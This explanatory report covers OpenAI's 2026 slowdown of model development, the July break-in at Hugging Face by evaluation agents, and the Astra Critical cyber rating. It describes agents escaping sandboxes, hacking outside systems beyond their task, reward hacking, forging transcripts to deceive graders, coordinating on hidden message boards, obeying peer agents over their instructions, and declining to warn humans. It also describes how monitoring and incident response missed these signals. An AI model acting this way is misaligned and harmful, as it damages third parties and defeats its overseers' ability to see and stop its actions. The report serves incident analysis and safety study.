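# OpenAI's August 2026 slowdown of model development to strengthen its safety practices

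## What OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had temporarily slowed development of its most advanced AI models while it strengthened the safeguards around them. The announcement was an unsigned post on its website, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, briefed reporters beforehand, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had discussed the decision with TIME the week before. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

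OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Many computing jobs involving Astra, then an unreleased model, also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Earlier, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had briefly stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did work on customer products.

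OpenAI also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability levels and the safeguards each level requires, so that it covered training and deployment together. It promised a technical report on the July incident "in the coming weeks" and published it eight days later. It also promised a post on its new monitoring system and more of its research on model behaviour, and it intended to involve outside organisations. It gave no dates for these plans or for the new framework, and it named no outside organisation. Before starting the large run, OpenAI wanted to assess how its models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather "more evidence of alignment", but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

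### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge but does not make it reliably do what people ask. It learns much of that in later stages, including reinforcement learning (RL). In an RL run, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model towards the behaviour that scored well. Developers also run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Staff may then use the model inside the company for coding and research before its public release, or deployment.

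Inference means running a trained or partly trained model to produce output, as when ChatGPT answers a question. RL and evaluations both depend on it. In RL, a model has to produce an attempt before a grader can score it. A company that halts inference in its research clusters therefore also halts the training and testing that need it. A workload is any single computing job, such as a training run, an evaluation or a small experiment, and compute is the processing power it uses.

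Frontier models can do harm before anyone outside the company can use them, because they now work as agents during training and testing. They pursue long tasks, run programs and operate tools, whereas a model that only wrote text for its developers to read could do little harm. Developers try to contain these agents in sandboxes, which, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, are isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses while restricting what code it can run and what it can reach. A sandbox is itself software, so a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one in it.

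Models in development are also less restrained than the ones customers use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that the company's research systems may not have finished their safety training. Staff also remove protections on purpose for some tests. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the July break-in, it explained that it had run the evaluation without the filters that stop released models from attempting high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

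OpenAI's own rules allow for such a slowdown. Its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

In the August post, OpenAI grouped its safeguards under alignment, monitoring and security. Alignment means making an AI system behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. Misalignment is a failure to do this, and a common form is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without accomplishing the task. OpenAI's example is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and keep collecting the same targets, and never finished the race. Reward hacking is more worrying in a model that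 can hack computers, because it may break into someone else's server to get a high score.

Monitoring means watching what a model does so that people can step in. One method is to read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Another is to use an activation classifier, which reads the model's internal activity and flags signs of concern. Both methods give an imperfect view. Forlini pointed to research, some of it from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, showing that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motives. Pachocki answered that OpenAI knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

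Security, in this sense, limits the damage a model can do if alignment and monitoring fail. It includes sandboxes, barriers between networks, and red-teaming, in which people or other models attack a system to find its weak points. OpenAI presented the three safeguards as reinforcing one another. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in his newsletter thezvi, objected to giving them equal standing. He thinks companies have to solve alignment, with monitoring and security as backups in case they fail.

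### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI named two developments in the post and then added a third. The first was the Hugging Face break-in, carried out mostly by an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and later called Internal Model 1 (IM1). The second was preliminary evidence that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated its flagship at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

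OpenAI gave its third reason, "rapid progress in our internal research", only half a sentence, with no figure or example. Pachocki said a little more at the briefing, where Forlini quotes him as taking Astra's result as evidence that new models would "do quite unprecedented things in the real world". More concretely, ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported at the end of August that OpenAI aimed to automate a junior AI researcher's job during 2026 and that, by its own account, Astra could already do that job. If models do part of the research that produces the next model, the next model may arrive sooner, leaving people less time to build safeguards.

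Of the three reasons, rapid progress was the hardest for an outsider to check on 18 August. Altman also told TIME, according to ThePrint, that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be on pre-training, so the fast gains presumably came from somewhere else. Mowshowitz guesses in thezvi that OpenAI was relying more on RL, with smarter models and longer tasks that required agents to coordinate, and that this was producing more misalignment along with more capability. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it an interest in describing its unreleased models as powerful.

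How much each reason mattered is less clear than the post makes it look. Forlini reported that at the briefing OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had underscored the urgency. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* also describes the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. Yet in July Altman had said that the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). And on 26 August OpenAI listed the delay to its frontier RL runs among its responses to the incident. Most plausibly, the break-in set off the first stoppages, and Astra and whatever else OpenAI was seeing in its research then widened and prolonged them.

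### "Various degrees of misalignment"

Altman went further than the post in an interview published in TIME on the day of the announcement, saying "I think it is a good time to slow down" (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Techmeme's summary, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*, attributes the decision to a collection of research observations in which unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Hiner's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control* adds from the same interview that the models were advancing faster than expected and that OpenAI had moved significant compute and a number of researchers to alignment and monitoring. Altman also said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum.

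In the post, OpenAI had mentioned only "signals" from upcoming models and a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour. It had not said that unreleased models, apart from those in the July incident, were misbehaving. Altman did say so, but his phrase could cover anything from a model that cheats on a coding test to one that works against its overseers, and in the quoted remarks he did not specify which models or what behaviour he meant. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took a message that Altman posted on X as a sign that Astra itself was misaligned. In the words it quotes, Altman wrote only that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

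Mowshowitz concluded in thezvi that misalignment was perhaps the main reason for the slowdown. The terms of the largest pause partly support this. If OpenAI had been worried only about weak sandboxes, it could have started the big RL run once it had repaired them. It chose to also wait for evidence about how the models behave, which better sandboxes cannot provide.

### The wording and the headlines

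Several outlets described the slowdown as still to come. Ruwitch (2026), writing for NPR six days after the announcement, used the future tense in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*. Hiner wrote that the new safeguards "will slow the pace" of development. Heath and TechSpot used the present tense.

Most of what OpenAI described had already happened. It "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and the two-week pause was over. The large RL run and many of the Astra workloads were still on hold, so the present tense is fair for those. OpenAI did not commit to any further slowdown in the post. "Will slow" is defensible in a limited sense, because delaying a run also delays the model it was meant to produce. Altman acknowledged this in a remark quoted in thezvi, saying that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the change "impacts further-out releases". OpenAI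 released Astra sixteen days after the announcement, though a reader who had seen only the NPR headline would have expected fewer releases in the weeks that followed.

Fortune's headline used the right tense but was too broad. "AI training" suggests all training, but the two-week pause covered RL on models meant for release, and OpenAI mentioned no pause in pre-training. eWeek's headline, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, was closer to what OpenAI announced, since most research continued.

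OpenAI's word for the slowdown was "pacing", a loose industry term for adjusting the speed of development so that safeguards can keep up. eWeek, citing The Verge, called the term deliberately fuzzy. It had spread that summer through Pacing the Frontier, an open letter that Pachocki signed. According to Hiner, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defined pacing more precisely in comments reported by Axios. She said it means that laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By that definition, the large RL run is the clearest case of pacing in the announcement, because OpenAI tied its start to evidence and set no date.

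OpenAI had also disclosed parts of the slowdown before 18 August. The length of the RL pause, the hold on the largest run and the plan to rewrite the framework were new that day, but the company had been talking about slower research for four weeks. The main dates are these:

- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. It was already tightening its systems "at the cost of research velocity".
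- 28 and 29 July: OpenAI added that the most capable model involved was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It said that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, would assess the models' behaviour.
- 30 July: Axios reported Altman's remark that the incident had forced a pause in training.
- First week of August: Michael Dalton, of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". His remark appears in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
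- 7 August: In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- 18 August: OpenAI published the pacing announcement, and TIME published Altman's interview.
- 26 August: OpenAI released its technical report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research released their own investigation the same day.
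- 1 September: OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
- 3 September: OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. In an interview that Axios (2026) published that day, Altman called the next generation of models "sobering for everybody".

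## The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings missed before it

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers to use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and took control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems. No one had told them to. They were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The immediate damage was limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers see the break-in as the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

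The agents got out of their sandboxes through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. They often had to install software packages to do their tasks, but the sandboxes had no direct internet access. OpenAI let them fetch the packages through Artifactory, which could reach the internet for that one purpose. Many agents shared the same Artifactory server and login.

### Notes between agents, May 2026

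On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files in Google Drive, which it could not open. According to OpenAI's technical report, nobody had meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and left a file on the server while trying. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein database, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on Artifactory that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The shared login allowed it to write files, so it did not have to hack anything.

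Other agents found such notes on 13 May and began adding their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by drawing on what others had posted. The same day, agents in an unrelated research job created a repository on Hugging Face with login tokens that its users had left exposed online. OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July attack.

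Around this time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI does not say whom the team told or what it did next. The delay was more serious because OpenAI was training IM1, the research model behind most of the later attack, while the board and the route to the internet were both open.

### Two alerts and a restart

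On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the episode among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

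The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found a user account that no employee had created and scripts that let the agents run commands on the server. They opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they started a rebuilt server, which no longer held the old messages, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

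The responders had treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired it competently, but they did not deal with the agents' habit of looking for ways out and sharing them. OpenAI says this was because the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But the responders to the 27 June alert had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The company did not get this information to the people who decided on the restart.

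OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary post it published the same day, it writes that they "should have". "Should have" fits the chronology better. No outsider has checked this part of OpenAI's account, since METR and Redwood Research did not assess its safeguards or its response.

### The attack, 7 to 13 July

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the restarted ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. Later that day they set up new message boards by a different method. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined it and posted over a thousand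 messages.

The attack then moved outwards in stages:

- On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal's own platform was not breached.
- On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board.
- Early on 11 July agents made Hugging Face's servers disclose some of their own passwords and keys. That afternoon they ran their first commands on those servers.
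- By 12 July they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI puts the time from the first foothold to this point at under 13 hours.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

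OpenAI did not stop the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators METR identified. METR suspects some outside process ended their runs, but it does not know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its staff had detected the intrusion themselves. They were already using open-source models to reconstruct it when OpenAI contacted them, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first disclosure.

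### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Booth reports that the company had gone to the police. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still active on its own systems. They had regained administrator control of Artifactory on 13 July. On 19 July, some exploited a recently published flaw to take over the machine hosting their sandbox. In a separate run that day, agents using another internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and created new administrator credentials for themselves. Between them, the agents gained control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers, and made parts of OpenAI's internal network potentially reachable from the internet. OpenAI says these actions played no part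 in the Hugging Face attack.

An alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials reached OpenAI at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Much of the worst activity happened in the five and a half hours between. According to OpenAI's event log, agents had stolen further credentials by 14:43 and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. They took full control of the underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48.

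On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When told about them, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of the credentials because of its own incident, and it and OpenAI realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

A week later OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The statement was limited to that break-in and to models planned for release. The model that created new administrator credentials inside OpenAI on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, though its later training was different and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

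### The causes OpenAI identified

OpenAI traces the behaviour to four patterns. One is reward hacking, which its training had accidentally encouraged. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original into its answer and received a high score, and training then reinforced what it had done. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward. When OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to IM1, it found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

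The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI had trained IM1 to keep working at hard problems. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

Some of these tasks have no legitimate solution, because the flaw the agent is supposed to use cannot lead to the flag. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs have this problem, well above OpenAI's 22%. OpenAI does not explain the gap. One possibility is that its models passed some impossible tasks by cheating, since its version of the test checked only whether the flag was right.

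The other two patterns concern how agents interact. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and it believes this behaviour carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. In the training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply. Agents also adopted goals from their peers without checking whether those peers had authority. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and ran the code.

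A few agents refused to take part. Others were oddly selective about what they objected to. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the leaked Hugging Face logins, judging by its name on the board.

The scale of the July attack was new, but OpenAI had already seen most of the behaviour behind it. OpenAI's own chronology makes it hard to accept the company's description of the incident as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. Agents built a message board in May, used another in June and started new ones within two days of the server being rebuilt in July. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved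 had tended to create such boards since at least May. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta also said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. To check how much might be missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

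The transcripts were far too long to read in full, many of them running to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search the records, then checked samples by hand. They acknowledge that Sol made mistakes they did not catch for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators. The broad counts are more reliable than the details about the agents' goals.

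About 1,200 agents used the board during the period and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. IM1 powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part in it.

The agents were better organised than OpenAI's first account suggested. One long-running agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and it had others recruit agents that were close to the end of their budgets. The recruits ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that the rest could learn from the results. One recruit that had agreed to do this reasoned: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it later tried to postpone the experiment, another agent pressed it to keep its promise.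 Reward hacking alone does not explain this, since an agent interested only in its own score would have refused.

#### Why they attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI and the outside investigators differ most over why the models broke in. OpenAI wrote in July that the models were trying to obtain test solutions, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out from public material how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they did not simply submit it. They spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer and hoped that files on Hugging Face would show them how it worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in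 finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model classified the agents' motives and interests, and METR did not have time to check the results closely.

OpenAI had never installed the check the agents were trying to defeat. They could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

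By the end of August OpenAI had moved partway towards METR's account. Its technical report still describes agents looking for solutions online, but its summary post explains that many of them kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right flag because of their reasoning about the scorer. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would deal with agents that try to copy them but would do little about agents that would break into a company to learn how to deceive their graders.

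#### Altered records and silence

The agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found that they had used it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they seldom reasoned about hiding from people.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. Neither organisation explains the discrepancy, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. The discrepancy matters for any safeguard that relies on records of what agents did. The agents do not seem to have tampered with their chains of thought,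 so those are better evidence here than the record of commands.

Those chains of thought show that many agents knew they were out of bounds. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also searched every transcript for agents that considered warning a human. It found between three and six, and none of them tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do so.

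### The safeguards that were missing

OpenAI had deliberately switched off the cyber filters for the test. The agents also lacked protections that have less to do with measuring skill: the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial agents to stay within bounds, and the "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how much these safeguards would have helped. The model's tendency to attack computer systems outside the task during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. These results are preliminary and come from the company's own experiments. Even a hundredfold reduction could still leave some attacks when tens of thousands of agents are running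 at once.

The missing chain-of-thought monitoring is harder to excuse, because a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning does not make the agent perform worse on the test. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but had not connected them to these evaluations. OpenAI does not say whether they covered the May and June training runs in which the message board first appeared. Either they covered those runs and did not prompt a response, or the monitoring gap extended beyond evaluations.

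OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible, because the agents had regained internet access three days before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and had a message board two and a half days before. They also wrote openly about what they were doing, which would have given a monitor plenty of evidence to detect.

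The claim is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a different incident. OpenAI had used its findings from this investigation to improve the monitor's recall, the share of real cases it catches, for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so the monitor should detect this incident. A better test would use misbehaviour that the designers had not studied. It would also measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, because staff who receive too many stop taking alarms seriously. OpenAI gave neither result with its claim.

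Paging staff also helps only if they act on it. OpenAI's security tool alerted staff on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing but left the evaluation running. A day's warning in July would have changed the outcome only if the people on call had been more ready to stop the test than their colleagues were in June. OpenAI didn't tighten its rules on when staff must stop a test until after the attack.

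## Astra and the rule on Critical models

No published rule explicitly obliged OpenAI to stop training after the Hugging Face break-in, but its Preparedness Framework contains an instruction to halt development of models at the Critical level. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at that level, and the company kept developing it under tighter controls. Whether the framework allowed this depends on a few words in it and on internal documents that OpenAI has not published.

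### How the framework works

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. A risk qualifies for tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also lists capabilities that it studies but does not yet track, including acting for long periods without human direction and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

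Each tracked category has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, the safeguards required during development must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

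A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It might automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A hardened system is one whose makers have added defences against intruders. The Critical threshold refers to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

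- It can use tools to find and build zero-day exploits of every level of severity, in many hardened and critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

The boundary between High and Critical is blurred. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* described High models as including those that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which is already close to the Critical condition on zero-days. The main remaining differences are that a Critical model can develop exploits of every severity across many systems, and that it needs less help. OpenAI has not quantified either. It released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and had a Critical one by September.

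To rate a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests, for which staff set indicative scores in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, which can ask for deeper study such as expert testing. The group weighs all the evidence, so no single score decides the rating. It also reviews a report on the safeguards, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.

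The advisory group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decisions and can make them without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI may consult outside experts, but it does not have to, and they have no vote.

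### The instruction to halt

If a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The instructions for the other two tracked categories are nearly identical.

Because the safeguards only have to be "specified" to end the halt, this sentence alone would let OpenAI resume work once it had written down what they must be, even if it had not built them. OpenAI also has a separate duty to have sufficient safeguards during development, which limits how far it could proceed with only a written specification. Together, the two provisions mean that OpenAI should stop until it knows what protection is adequate, and then continue only where that protection is in place.

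In the framework, OpenAI does not define "development", which might or might not include evaluations, safety research or training the next model in the same family. It also does not commit to publishing the Critical standard or say who must approve it. It is also unclear whether a suspected Critical rating is enough to trigger the halt. The duty to add safeguards covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but the halt instruction, which appears beside the threshold, does not mention forecasts.

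OpenAI had not filled these gaps by the time it needed the rule. The framework's appendix gives many examples of safeguards, all for the High level. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written when the 2025 revision came out, welcomed the revision's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI didn't say what level of assurance safeguards had to reach, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity.

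### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra, reached on the night of 6 August after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, was that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

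"Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached", but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, says the company has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not show that they hadn't. OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, citing additional evidence and further tests.

That announcement included Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra got this score even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, warns that Astra may have come across some of these flaws in its training data, which may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to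 exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that.

OpenAI therefore built an internal set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. On this set, Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and generated much less text. It also discovered two unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. Those discoveries are more relevant to the Critical threshold than the perfect score is, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and both sets start from known ones.

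The expert-led assessments came closest to testing the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of widely used, hardened software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to break in. They supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, although this version lacked some of the public release's defences. The specialists then asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and did not disclose the products' names.

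Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, ran its own evaluations. The table sets its results beside two of OpenAI's.

| Test | Run by | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
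| Sandbox Bench: breaking software modelled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: working out how programs operate without their source code, in up to four attempts | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |

The Sandbox Bench result matters most for OpenAI's own security. The software in that test resembles components of the systems OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI says it has other barriers around these components. But Astra broke ten of the tested components, up from one for its predecessor, which is a good reason to strengthen the research environment before running the model in it at scale.

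Irregular's findings support the Critical rating less strongly than the totals suggest. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. OpenAI's specialists did see Astra succeed against hardened software, but the two targets described in the system card are hardly the "many" critical systems in the threshold.

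OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Astra could do this across "many well-protected systems". That wording follows the zero-day condition, and the company has not separately claimed that Astra meets the condition on new attack strategies. The published evidence shows that Astra can compromise some hardened systems with very little human help, but the claim about many systems is based on OpenAI's judgement or on results it has not released. A mistaken Critical rating would err on the side of safety, because the rating brings stricter safeguards.

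OpenAI could also use its discretion the other way, and some critics want to take that discretion away. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post from May 2026, argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is too permissive, cannot be measured and contains "a built-in escape hatch". It proposes halting development when an independent body determines that a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, has passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

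A fixed number judged by outsiders would be much harder to dispute, but it would depend on a test that stays reliable as models improve. ExploitBench could no longer distinguish Astra's strongest setting from its weakest. The post's other suggestion, an independent judge, is more robust because a judge can consider several kinds of evidence and discard a test that is no longer reliable.

OpenAI's rating of Astra for self-improvement shows why it matters who does the rating. OpenAI placed the model below even the High threshold. High means an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's experienced researchers hours or days to fix, which was still under the company's indicative score for High. Yet OpenAI had also reportedly described Astra as able to do a junior AI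 researcher's job. The two statements are compatible, since junior and mid-career are different levels, but OpenAI alone decides where to draw the line between them.

### Whether OpenAI followed its rule

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. It said on 18 August that some training and evaluations of the model met them.

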